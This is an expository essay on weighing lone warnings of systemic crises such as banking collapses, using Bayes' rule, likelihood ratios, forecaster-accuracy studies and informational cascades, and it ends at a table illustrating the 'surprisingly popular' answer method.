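# How much weight lone warnings of systemic crises deserve

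## What a lone warning is and how to measure its worth

A systemic crisis is a failure that spreads through a whole system, such as a banking collapse or a pandemic. A lone warning is a public statement that such a crisis is coming, made by one person or a very small group against the view of most relevant experts. Forecasters have to decide how far such a warning should change their estimates, and funders and officials have to decide whether to spend money responding to it. This is an old question in finance, public health and environmental policy, and warnings about artificial intelligence have recently revived it.

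Lone warnings are hard to judge because every crisis has someone whose warning was ignored, but every calm year also has several people warning of a crisis. In December 2008, at the height of the banking crisis, the governor of Australia's central bank said he knew of nobody who had predicted it. The economist Dirk Bezemer's *No One Saw This Coming* (2009) lists twelve analysts who had publicly warned of a housing-led recession, most of them years ahead.

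Before the event, nobody can be sure which warnings will prove right. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows (1998) sorted warners into three types from folklore. Chicken Little panicked over nothing, the boy who cried wolf gave false alarms about a real danger, and Cassandra was always right but never believed. With the year 2000 approaching, Meadows could not tell which type the people alarmed about the "Y2K" computer date fault resembled, and described herself as "medium-worried".

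### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

An estimate has to start from the base rate, which is how often that kind of crisis occurs in a given period, regardless of who warns of it. Financial crises have a longer statistical record than most other kinds. *Financial crises* (Sufi and Taylor, 2021) reports that recessions with a banking crisis began in about 4% of peacetime country-years in the advanced economies between 1870 and 2008. The figure was 6% before the First World War and zero from 1946 to 1972.

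Two facts about the warner then matter. The hit rate is the share of crises that the warner warned of beforehand. The false-alarm rate is the share of crisis-free periods in which the warner sounded the alarm anyway. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs how evidence should change a belief, ties them to the base rate. Write C for a crisis in the coming year and W for a warning:

P(C | W) = P(W | C) × P(C) / P(W)

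P(no C | W) = P(W | no C) × P(no C) / P(W)

Dividing the upper line by the lower one removes P(W), the overall chance of hearing a warning, and leaves the rule in its odds form:

odds after the warning = odds before the warning × (hit rate / false-alarm rate)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. It tells a forecaster how far a warning should move the odds.

Suppose that crises strike in 4% of years, and that a particular warner has a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. The likelihood ratio is 3. The odds before the warning are 4 to 96, or 1 to 24. Multiplying by 3 gives 1 to 8, which is a probability of one in nine, or about 11%. Counting years gives the same answer:

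| In 1,000 years | Crisis | No crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner sounds the alarm | 24 | 192 | 216 |
| Warner stays silent | 16 | 768 | 784 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Of the 216 warnings, 24 come true, or about 11%. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value. Only 16 of the 784 years without a warning bring a crisis, so the absence of a warning should halve the estimated chance of a crisis, from 4% to about 2%.

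A permanent pessimist, who predicts a crisis in nearly every period, has a hit rate close to 100%. The false-alarm rate is also close to 100%, so the ratio of the two is about 1, and a forecaster who put the chance of a crisis at 4% before the pessimist's warning would leave it at about 4% afterward. Bezemer calls this the stopped clock syndrome, after the clock that is right twice a day. Ranking by hit rate alone would put the pessimist above the warner in the example.

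Similar arithmetic explains why someone warns of a crisis even in calm years. If twenty commentators decide independently, each with the same 60% chance of warning before a crisis and 20% chance in a calm year, then on average four will warn in a calm year, and the chance that none will is about 1%. "Somebody warned of this" is therefore true of practically every year, crisis or not, and has a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1. The ratio of 3 applies only to a warner the forecaster chose beforehand. Choosing one afterwards introduces selection bias, because the warners people remember are mostly the ones who were right.

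A human warner with a likelihood ratio of 3 would compare well with the economic statistics that Edison (2000), in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, tested as alarms for currency crises in 28 countries. Researchers in that field use a noise-to-signal ratio, which is the false-alarm rate divided by the hit rate, the inverse of the likelihood ratio. Edison's indicators ranged from 0.26 to 2.7, so the best had a likelihood ratio of just under 4, while the worst was more likely to sound in calm months than before crises. An alarm can deserve trust when it sounds and still miss many crises. The real exchange rate ranked first on the noise-to-signal ratio but only fifteenth when Edison counted the crises that each indicator had signalled at least once.

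The base rate varies over time because, as Sufi and Taylor stress, financial crises are not random draws and tend to follow fast credit growth and high asset prices. A forecaster who can see a credit boom should start above 4%, and should then give a warning weight only for what it adds to the evidence of the boom. Somebody who warns whenever credit grows fast may have a ratio of 3 against the average year but only 1 against other boom years.

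Nobody can measure one person's hit rate well, also because crises are rare. With a 4% chance of a crisis each year, a forty-year career in one country covers one or two. The ratio therefore has to come from a group of similar warners, or from a method with a longer record, and it will be rough.

### The false-alarm rate and the share of warnings that prove false

The warner in the example raises a false alarm in 20% of calm years, and 89% of the warnings (192 of 216) prove false. A critic who says that about nine in ten warnings were wrong and a defender who says that the warner kept quiet in four out of five calm years are both correct. Public argument often confuses the two figures.

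Specialists also confuse the false alarm rate with the false alarm ratio. In *False alarms and close calls*, Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) gave the "false alarm rate" of US tornado warnings in 2003 as 76%, meaning that about three warnings in four proved false. They later published a correction, *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), explaining that the word should have been "ratio". They also checked 26 articles in American meteorological journals that used these terms and found that ten did not use them consistently with the accepted definitions.

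Lawyers call a similar mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. If an innocent person would have a one-in-a-million chance of matching the evidence, someone making this mistake concludes that a person who matches has a one-in-a-million chance of being innocent. In *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony*, Cuellar (2025) recommends that forensic experts use likelihood ratios to avoid it.

When an event is rare, most of a skilled forecaster's warnings can be false. *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022) discusses John Finley, a US Army sergeant who made 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado" in the spring of 1884. Finley warned of a tornado 100 times, and 72 of those warnings were false. The other 28 caught 55% of the 51 tornadoes that occurred, and he gave false alarms in only 2.6% of the cases without a tornado.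 His likelihood ratio was therefore about 21, far above any in Edison's study.

Critics soon pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right in 98.2% of cases, against Finley's 96.6%. Ebert and Milne conclude that plain accuracy is the wrong test for rare events. They prefer the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, a score that C. S. Peirce proposed in the same year. Finley scores 0.52 on it, while a forecaster who always gives the same answer, whether "tornado" or "no tornado", scores zero.

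The consensus is the view that most relevant experts or forecasters hold at the time of the warning. In quiet times it is usually "no crisis", which is right nearly every year. That record alone is weak evidence that the experts would see a crisis coming. Much the same caution applies to superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusual accuracy on short-range questions in forecasting tournaments, because an event with a base rate of 4% a year will seldom occur within the period a short-range question covers.

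### Four conditions for scoring a warning

These rates are meaningful only if someone can determine which warnings came true. Bezemer had to do this when choosing the twelve analysts, and the tests in that study are easy to adapt to other kinds of crisis.

- The warning is public. The warner made it openly, before the event, and does not depend on a friend's recollection of it.
- It names an event. Bezemer did not accept a forecast of falling house prices alone; the analyst had to foresee the recession as well. For banking crises, the usual test in the research that Sufi and Taylor survey is the closure or suspension of a large part of the banking system, or heavy state intervention to save it.
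- It sets a time limit. Edison, for instance, counts a signal as good only if a crisis follows within 24 months.
- It gives a reason. With enough people guessing, some will be right, but lucky guessers have little theory in common. A stated reason also gives other people something to check before the deadline.

Even the forecasters Bezemer selected meet these conditions unevenly. Fred Harrison, a British commentator, wrote in 2005 that the property market would reach its tipping point at the end of 2007 or in early 2008. Nouriel Roubini, an economist at New York University, wrote that year that real house prices would probably fall by at least 30% within three years. Kurt Richebächer, who wrote an investment newsletter, said in 2001 that the housing bubble would burst "in the foreseeable future". Harrison and Roubini could have been shown to be clearly wrong by a known date, but it is hard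 to name a year by which Richebächer could have been.

### Warnings that resist scoring

The most common problem is that a warning sets no deadline. In November 2010, 23 economists, investors and writers sent a letter to Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, warning that its bond purchases risked "currency debasement and inflation". This was hardly a lone warning, but it had the same problem. Four years later inflation was still muted. Bloomberg's *Fed Critics Say ’10 Letter Warning Inflation Still Right* (2014) draws on interviews with nine of the signers, and all who commented stood by the letter. The historian Niall Ferguson referred Bloomberg to a blog post that invited readers to "note the absence of a date". Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former head of the Congressional Budget Office, said more frankly that "the clever thing forecasters do is never give a number and a date."

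A warning with no deadline is more likely to come true the longer one waits. If crises occur in 4% of years, independently of one another, such a warning has an even chance of coming true within 17 years, even if the warner knows nothing.

Warnings are also hard to score when only part of the predicted harm occurs. One signer, the newsletter publisher James Grant, told Bloomberg that there was plenty of inflation, only on Wall Street and not necessarily at the checkout counter. That looks like changing the prediction to fit the outcome. But partial credit is sometimes fair. Barnes and colleagues object that official scoring treats every tornado warning as a hit or a miss and gives forecasters no credit for a close call, and Sufi and Taylor concede that a yes-or-no label for banking crises is somewhat crude. Grades of severity would help in both fields, as long as scorers set them before anyone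 knows the outcome.

The hardest cases are warnings that prevent what they predict. The novelist David Brin calls them self-preventing prophecies in *The Self-Preventing Prophecy*, and his leading example is George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Such a warning enters the record as a false alarm. Suppose that people act on the 24 true warnings in the table above and avert half of those crises. The record then contains 28 crises, 12 of which the warner foresaw, and 204 false alarms in 972 calm years. The apparent hit rate drops to 43%, the false-alarm rate rises to 21%, and the likelihood ratio falls from 3 to about 2, although the warner is no less perceptive than before.

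The claim that a warning averted the crisis it predicted is also a convenient excuse, so it needs limits. A warning that everybody ignored cannot have prevented anything, which rules out the excuse for many lone warnings. Where only some people acted, their outcomes can be compared with those of the people who did not. *The Self-Defeating Prophecy (and How it Works)*, a blog essay from Unintended Consequences, accepts that repairs may have averted a Y2K disaster in the countries that invested heavily in them, then asks about the other countries. If computers in the unprepared countries kept running much as usual, the danger was smaller than the warners thought.

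### Weight in belief and weight in action

A warning's weight in belief, discussed so far, is how much it changes someone's estimate of the probability of a crisis. Its weight in action is how much it changes what they do, and the two need not match. A forecaster whose estimate rises from 4% to 11% still thinks a crisis is unlikely, but a funder with the same 11% estimate may reasonably pay for a precaution if it costs little enough compared with the harm.

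Weather services routinely accept some false alarms in order to miss fewer events. According to the verification guide of CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, deliberately over-forecasting a rare event, such as fog at an airport, may be justified when a miss is costly. The US National Weather Service's official target allows up to 71% of its tornado warnings to be false, according to *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025).

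Their evaluation also illustrates how trying to reduce false alarms can make warnings less protective. After 2011 the share of false warnings fell slightly, but more tornadoes struck without warning and people had less time to take shelter. Bewley and colleagues could not establish the cause, but they cite research suggesting that forecasters had begun to hold back warnings to avoid false alarms.

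Disagreements about lone warnings mostly involve three views. Some people would heavily discount the warning because lone dissenters from a consensus are usually wrong. Others would judge it by factors such as its reasoning and the warner's record, and pay little attention to how many people share it. Still others would act on a warning that is probably wrong if the possible harm is great enough. The first and third views are compatible, since a person can discount the forecast and still fund the precaution.

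## The case for giving lone warnings little weight

People who would discount lone warnings accept that somebody foresaw nearly every crisis. They argue that this is not strong evidence of good judgment, because poor forecasters make more startling predictions than good ones and so sometimes have more startling successes. The best-known evidence comes from *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), by the management scholars Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang. The paper derives the claim from a mathematical model of forecasting, then checks it against two laboratory experiments and the published forecasts of professional economists.

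### Denrell and Fang's evidence

The professional forecasts came from a survey in which the *Wall Street Journal* asks a panel of economists to predict interest rates, inflation and other figures, and publishes their answers by name. Denrell and Fang took the interest-rate and inflation forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005. They classed a forecast or an outcome as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the panel's average forecast. They compared each economist's correct extreme forecasts with that economist's overall accuracy.

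Denrell (2013) reports in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that the analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, had the worst overall record. That analyst's forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. The economists who stayed closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate. In the last survey of the period, Sung Won Sohn was one of the few who correctly predicted high inflation, and credited a visit to a Californian maker of $250 jeans that could not keep up with demand. Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the previous two surveys.

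The laboratory experiments showed the same pattern. Participants whose wild bets succeeded were on average the worst predictors, but other people remembered them for their successes. Denrell thinks personality and outlook explain much of this, because a tolerance for risk and nonconformity leads the same person to make an occasional successful prediction and many failed ones.

### Why the worse forecaster looks like a prophet

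In NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang attributes frequent predictions of extreme outcomes to overreaction. Such outcomes are rare, so a forecaster who uses all the available information seldom predicts them, while one who reads too much into a single piece of news often does.

A small example shows how this works. Suppose that the true value of some quantity, θ, follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Two forecasters see the same signal, s = θ + ε, where ε is noise that also has mean 0 and variance 1. Half of the signal's variation comes from the truth and half from the noise, so the best forecast is s/2, and the careful forecaster gives exactly that. The overreactor takes the signal at face value and forecasts s. Their errors are:

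careful forecaster: s/2 − θ = (ε − θ)/2

overreactor: s − θ = ε

Averaged over all cases, the careful forecaster's mean squared error is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, and the overreactor's is 1, twice as large. When the truth turns out to be 3, the careful forecaster's mean squared error rises to (1 + 3²)/4 = 2.5, while the overreactor's is still 1. A value of 3 or higher occurs about once in 740 cases.

| | Careful forecaster | Overreactor |
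|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error, all cases | 0.5 | 1 |
| Mean squared error when the truth is 3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Chance of forecasting 3 or more when the truth is 3 | 0.1% | 50% |
| Share of all forecasts that are 3 or more | 0.001% | 1.7% |

Almost everyone who had foreseen such an event would be an overreactor. Overreactors forecast 3 or more about twelve times as often as it happens. Overall, the careful forecaster's expected error is smaller in 92% of cases, and the overreactor's is smaller only when the truth is more than about 1.73 from the average.

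Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, obtained a similar reversal with a much cruder forecaster. They simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared an ideal forecast with an "extremist" one that always added 2.5 to the ideal forecast. Over all outcomes, the extremist's mean squared error was about ten times as large, 6.96 against 0.67. When they scored only the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. They conclude that "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy" if people judge forecasts only after a catastrophe.

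*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy 2023) recommends sorting forecasts by what the forecaster predicted and then looking at what happened. About 10% of the years given a 10% chance of a financial crisis should contain one. The careful forecaster in the example passes this test because the truth averages 1.5 whenever that forecaster gives 1.5. The overreactor fails because the truth also averages 1.5 after a forecast of 3. Sorting by outcome comes more naturally after a disaster, but it makes even an honest forecaster look complacent.

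### Selection and hindsight

Some commentators will also predict crashes correctly by luck. Suppose that 1,000 commentators each predict a crash at random in 5% of years. When a crash comes, about 50 of them will have predicted it, and after two crashes, two or three will have predicted both. Journalists can then interview someone who has been right twice, even though that person's next warning has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it is equally likely whether or not a crash is coming.

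Denrell holds that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to be a fluke than a sign of skill. That depends on how many forecasters are skilled. If 10 of the 1,000 commentators each have a 60% chance of calling any given crash, independently of how they did on other crashes, and the other 990 guess as before, then about six skilled commentators and 50 lucky ones will call the first crash. Someone who called it has an 11% chance of being skilled. After two crashes, an expected 3.6 skilled commentators and 2.5 lucky ones will have called both, and the chance rises to 59%. If only two of the thousand were skilled, it would be 22%. Nobody knows the real proportion of skilled forecasters for financial crises, let alone for pandemics.

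People find it hard to correct for selection bias even when they notice it. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), participants saw examples of successful firms whose founders had either all dropped out of college or all graduated, and were then asked to bet on a new firm. They acknowledged that the examples were biased but still drew false conclusions from them. The few people celebrated for foreseeing a crisis are a similarly biased sample.

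Hindsight bias also makes old warnings look better argued than they were. In experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who knew how an obscure historical episode had ended judged that ending more likely than people who had the same background facts but did not know the ending. Readers today know what happened after a 2005 warning about house prices, so they notice the facts that supported it and easily forget the ones that made sensible economists doubt it at the time.

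### Distance from the crowd in forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments cover more people and a much wider range of questions than the *Wall Street Journal* survey. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) analysed 515 people who worked alone in the Good Judgment Project, which took part in a tournament that IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. They split each person's questions randomly into two halves, then measured how far the person's probabilities were from the crowd's on one half and how inaccurate the person was on the other. People further from the crowd tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of 0.60. Inaccuracy on one half correlated with inaccuracy on the other at 0.74, so distance from the crowd predicted a person's errors nearly as well as the person's own record did.

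A smaller study, *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2021), supports the same conclusion. It followed 175 people through five rounds of forecasts on eleven questions, such as the result of the 2020 US presidential election. People's scores against the crowd's forecasts correlated at 0.66 with their scores against the outcomes. Scoring against the crowd was better at identifying poor forecasters than at distinguishing good ones from very good ones. An outlier in a group like this is probably wrong, but the method could easily miss one who knows something the others do not. Atanasov and Himmelstein relay the same caution about accurate forecasters with unusual views.

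In the Good Judgment data, forecasters who disagreed with the crowd tended to be less accurate. Confident forecasters, whose first forecasts were closer to 0% or 100%, were slightly more accurate than those who hedged, but a forecaster can be confident while agreeing with the crowd.

Forecasts far from the crowd's average tend to be less accurate because that average usually beats most individual forecasts. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academic experts to predict the effects of 15 experimental treatments, and 96% of the experts did worse than the average of their forecasts. But the crowd's advantage is smaller in economic forecasting, which is closer to predicting financial crises. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) covers 8,650 sets of forecasts from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's records. In about 30% of them, a forecaster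 picked at random had a better than even chance of beating the crowd.

When nearly everyone errs in the same direction, averaging cannot remove the error, and around half of the forecasters end up closer to the truth than the average does. An expert consensus that has missed a coming crisis is in this position. The choice of crowd also matters. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016), which uses data from a multi-year forecasting competition, finds that small crowds of proven forecasters beat larger, less selective ones. Disagreement with superforecasters should therefore count against a warner more than disagreement with commentators in general.

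Comparing a warning with the views of a crowd is especially tempting when the outcome won't be known for decades. In a tournament on existential risks, the forecasters who best predicted other people's views also gave lower estimates of the chance of extinction, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

### Rewards for extreme forecasts

Forecasters also have reasons to state more extreme views than they hold. LeCompte's *Why Gurus Go to Extremes* summarizes a 2007 paper in which Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler used game theory to study forecasters who want to beat one another. A forecaster who gives the same probability as everyone else cannot beat them, so competitors push their stated probabilities toward 0% or 100%, accepting a worse expected score for a better chance of winning. Lichtendahl and Winkler suggest that decision makers move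 the stated probabilities back toward 50%.

This correction is awkward for rare events because it would lower a warner's 90% but also raise a reassuring expert's 1%, perhaps far above anything the evidence supports. Adjusting toward the base rate is better, for the same reason that the careful forecaster in the example moves the signal toward the average. Still, an expert who announces that a crisis is impossible may also be exaggerating for an audience.

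Lone warnings can also bring rewards outside the laboratory. Tichy notes that someone who predicts a financial crisis faces no penalty while the economy does well, and gets television interviews and book sales if the crisis comes. *Competitive Dynamics in Forecasting* (2016) recounts that investors gave the bank analyst Meredith Whitney star status when she broke with the trend in 2007 and downgraded bank stocks to "sell". Atanasov and Himmelstein cite Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts, in which the more famous experts tended to be more overconfident (a correlation of 0.33).

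Denrell says that he and Fang chose the *Wall Street Journal* survey because its forecasters had no incentive to be optimistic, but those forecasters may still have wanted to stand out. In *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, Mitchell and Pearce (2004) studied the same survey from 1982 to 2002, and their results suggest that independent forecasters made more radical predictions than economists at financial institutions. In earlier work they review, Owen Lamont had argued that forecasters who own their firms gain most from publicity, and had found that they strayed further from the average. Lamont also found that forecasters grow more extreme with age, but Mitchell and Pearce could not confirm this. They did find that most of the economists in the survey predicted less accurately than a random walk, which for interest rates amounts to assuming no change.

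Some economists argue that incentives have the opposite effect and make forecasters herd toward the average. Both effects could operate at once, with employees of large institutions staying close to their colleagues while independent commentators look for attention. Both would make the public gap between a lone warner and the consensus larger than the real disagreement, so a listener who corrected only the warner's forecast would correct too little.

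Officials can face pressure to warn too much. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for not warning the public about the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld the official's sentence, which an appeal had already reduced. Lerch and colleagues cite the case as an example of people judging forecasters only after extreme events. An expert who remembers the trial has a personal reason to warn even when the probability of a disaster is too low to justify a warning.

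### Epistemic modesty

Philosophers reach a similar conclusion by asking what people should believe when they discover that someone equally competent disagrees with them. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga argues that the feeling of having reasoned well should not settle the matter, since the other person has it too. Each person should instead rely on how likely they would have thought they were to be right, before considering the question, if the two disagreed about this sort of thing. For two people with equal records, that probability is one half.

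Gregory Lewis applied this to whole communities of experts in a 2017 Effective Altruism Forum essay, *In defence of epistemic modesty*. Lewis argues that people should not give their own reasoning extra weight just because it is theirs, but should count it as one more opinion among those of similarly qualified people. He distinguishes how a question looks to someone from their own reasoning alone from what they should believe after taking everyone else's views into account.

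Averaging expert estimates can leave a lone warning with little influence. Suppose that 99 experts put the chance of a crisis next year at 1%, and one equally reliable expert puts it at 50%. The simple average is 1.49%. The dissenter has raised the estimate by about half, but a crisis remains very unlikely, and a modest dissenter should privately believe something close to 1.49% as well.

A modest dissenter can still speak up. Averaging expert opinions is useful only if the experts report their own views. If they each report the consensus instead, later listeners will mistake one repeated opinion for many independent ones. A dissenter can honestly say "I put the chance of a crisis at 50%, and most of my colleagues disagree", which lets the audience decide how much weight to give each view.

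This argument is weakest where it assumes that all the experts are equally reliable on this question. Elga's rule depends on a person's expected reliability in the circumstances of the disagreement, and for a rare crisis there may be hardly any record from which to estimate it. Modesty is a demanding rule in a disagreement about next quarter's inflation, where everyone has a long record, but less so when the experts' past successes came in conditions unlike those the warner describes.

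### How far the argument reaches rare disasters

A review on the trading site Daily Speculations complained that Denrell and Fang had used only three years of data, by then about ten years old. The objection is fair because the survey had been running since 1981. Three years contain few independent tests, since economists tend to make errors in the same direction. Mitchell and Pearce found that in about half of the surveys they studied, most of the panel's errors on short-term interest rates were in the same direction. One unexpected turn in rates could therefore give an unusual forecaster several correct extreme forecasts at once, or several bad misses.

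The same reviewer suspected a statistical artefact in the correlation of 0.53 that Denrell and Fang found between economists' rate of correct extreme calls and the size of their average error. Someone who makes many extreme forecasts will have more hits and usually larger errors, so some of this correlation would appear even if nobody had any skill. Denrell and Fang could reply that this is their point, since many hits often mean only that a forecaster made many attempts. The correlation still doesn't show how often an extreme call came true.

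The sample also contains nothing like a systemic crisis. No US banking crisis occurred between July 2002 and July 2005, and a forecast could count as extreme without predicting one. If the panel's average forecast for inflation was 2.5%, a forecast of 3.1% passed the 20% test. The tournament evidence has a similar limit, as the median question in the Good Judgment data lasted 81 days. These studies show that people who depart from the consensus on ordinary questions are usually worse forecasters. Applying this to collapses and pandemics assumes that the same habits of mind are at work there, which is plausible but untested. The later forecasts of people who foresaw the 2008 crisis are a closer test.

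A poor forecaster can still give useful warnings. In the overreactor example, the true value is at least 2 in 2.3% of cases. If every forecast of 2 or more counts as a warning of such an event, the overreactor warns before 64% of these events and in only 6.6% of the other cases. The likelihood ratio is nearly 10, better than that of any of the currency-crisis indicators that Edison tested, and 18% of the warnings come true. The careful forecaster sees the same signal and has half the mean squared error, but almost never forecasts a value of 2 or more, and so would be useless as an alarm without also giving a probability for extreme outcomes. A listener who knows about the overreaction can correct for it by halving the forecast, without losing any information.

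The argument for discounting therefore supports shrinking an extreme forecast, and shrinking it more when the warner's information is noisier. If the noise has a variance of 9 instead of 1, an overreactor still warns before 55% of the extreme events, but also in 26% of the other cases. The likelihood ratio drops to about 2, and fewer than one warning in twenty comes true. After a few crises, the two overreactors would have similar lists of successes, so telling them apart would require counting their false alarms.

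## The case for judging the warning rather than counting heads

Averaging expert opinions gives a lone warner little influence, but it assumes that each expert brings some separate evidence. If 98 experts reject a warning because the first two did, the agreement of all hundred is little better evidence than the opinions of those two. People who favor judging the warning itself argue that expert majorities often form this way.

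### How a hundred experts can share the evidence of two

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how rational people can settle on a wrong answer by learning from one another. In an informational cascade, each person does best to ignore their own evidence and copy the people who went before.

Suppose analysts announce, one after another, whether they think a crisis is coming. Before anyone sees any evidence, a crisis is as likely as not. Each analyst has private evidence that is right two times in three, and hears the earlier announcements but not the evidence behind them.

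The first analyst announces what their evidence suggests, so the second can work out what the first one saw. If the second analyst's evidence agrees, they repeat the announcement. If it conflicts, the two cancel out, and the second analyst might as well go by their own evidence.

Suppose the first two analysts have both said "no crisis", but the third analyst's evidence points to a crisis. Each piece of evidence changes the odds by a factor of two, so the odds of no crisis are 2 × 2 × 1/2, or 2 to 1. The third analyst therefore says "no crisis". The fourth analyst learns nothing from this, because the third would have said it whatever their evidence showed. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after that.

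When a crisis is coming, the first two analysts both miss it one time in nine and are both right four times in nine. The other four times, they disagree and the third analyst starts afresh. With these restarts included, the group is wrong one time in five. If a hundred analysts pooled their evidence, they would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

If a hundred announcements of "no crisis" were independent, each would double the odds against a crisis. In the cascade, all hundred together multiply those odds by only 4, so a listener should still put the chance of a crisis at 20%. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that an analyst with evenly balanced evidence tosses a coin, which makes the second announcement less informative. The odds against a crisis are then only 2.5 to 1, and the group ends up wrong two times in seven.

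In this situation, if one more analyst reports evidence of a crisis instead of following the others, the listener's estimate should rise from 20% to 33%. The dissenter in the earlier averaging example moved the estimate by only half a percentage point, because averaging treats all hundred opinions as equally informative.

Starting from even odds is unrealistic for a rare crisis. With a base rate of 4%, one piece of evidence for a crisis raises the probability only to about 8%. Analysts asked whether a crisis was more likely than not would all say no from the start, whatever they had seen, so their agreement would not be evidence either way.

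Asking for probabilities solves this problem, because an analyst who says 8% has seen different evidence from one who says 2%. In their survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) explain that cascades do not normally form when people's answers can vary continuously with their evidence. Adding a single middle option can make matters worse, though. If the evidence is right 70% of the time and large errors are much worse than small ones, everyone may choose "halfway" regardless of what they have seen.

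The order in which people speak also matters. If the first speaker is known to be slightly better informed than the rest, everyone else copies that person, and the group's decision rests on one person's evidence. According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority, which reduces this risk. Overconfident people can also help, because they rely on their own evidence and so reveal it to everyone who speaks later.

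Laboratory experiments suggest that people copy each other less than the model predicts. Weizsäcker's *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010) combined 13 experiments. They included 29,923 decisions by 2,813 participants, according to Overcoming Bias' *The Wisdom Of Others*. The average participant went against their own evidence only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1. The third analyst in the example faces odds of exactly 2 to 1, so the average participant would not have joined the cascade. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) dispute the method and argue that it can find irrationality where there is none.

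Evidence of copying also comes from outside the laboratory. The 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues cites field experiments in which professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's mistakes even when their own information pointed the other way. It also cites a study of transplant patients who refused good kidneys because earlier patients had refused them. Most expert majorities probably fall somewhere between full independence and a pure cascade. A forecaster can get some idea of where by asking how many of the experts have analysed the problem themselves.

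### Reputation and institutions

In a cascade, people sincerely believe what they say. Experts may also publicly agree with a view they privately doubt. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argue that managers can rationally protect their reputations by copying other managers' investments and ignoring substantial information of their own. They assume that good managers tend to have similar information, so they are wrong together when events surprise everyone. A manager who fails with the others therefore looks unlucky, while one who fails alone looks incompetent. In a comment on the paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that such herding hardly ever requires good managers' information to be correlated, so it could be more common than Scharfstein and Stein thought.

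Suppose that half of all analysts are good and always know whether a crisis is coming, while the other half guess. An employer takes two analysts' forecasts at face value and must rate them long before the outcome. Two good analysts would never disagree, so if these two do, at least one of them is guessing. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the second analyst is good is 60% if they agree and 33% if they disagree. The second analyst can thus get a better rating by repeating the first one's forecast. If the next crisis is decades away, this may be the only rating that affects the analyst's career.

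Devenow and Welch (1996) add that some managers "hide in the herd" so that nobody can evaluate them. The pressure to conform may help explain why economists miss so many recessions. Anonymous surveys offer a partial check, because experts who are only protecting their reputations should answer differently when nobody can identify them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and rationality, argues in the book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) that institutions leave errors uncorrected for three main reasons. Decision-makers may gain nothing from being right, people who know better may be unable to prove it to them, or a solution may require many people to change their behaviour at once.

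Financial markets correct some errors well because anyone who spots an overpriced share can profit by betting against it. Houses are much harder to bet against, so they can stay overpriced even when some people know it. During the American housing boom a few investors found an indirect way, by betting against mortgage bonds. Yudkowsky's leading example is the Bank of Japan, whose policy he thought far too tight. He sided with economists who had already criticised the bank and argued that its governors had little personal incentive to get the policy right.

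Nearly every institution has some poor incentives, including those that are right. If experts would say "no crisis" whether or not one was coming, their consensus has a likelihood ratio of 1 and isn't evidence either way. A forecaster should then return to the base rate, perhaps 4%, and go higher only if the warner's own evidence justifies it.

### Finding an informed minority

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a way to find out whether a minority knows something that the majority doesn't. They ask people to answer a question and predict how others will answer it, then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted. For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people say "yes" and expect others to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg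 usually expect to be outnumbered, so "no" turns out to be more common than the group predicted.

The same method could apply to a crisis. Suppose that 30% of analysts will find signs of a crisis in their data if one is coming, and 5% will find such signs if none is coming. The analysts all know these figures and initially put the chance of a crisis at 20%. Those who find signs raise their estimate to 60%, answer "crisis", and expect 20% of analysts to give that answer. The others lower their estimate to about 16%, answer "no crisis", and expect about 9% of analysts to answer "crisis".

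| | A crisis is coming | No crisis is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts who answer "crisis" | 30% | 5% |
| Average prediction of that share | 12% | 9% |
| Majority answer | No crisis | No crisis |
| Surprisingly popular answer | Crisis | No crisis |

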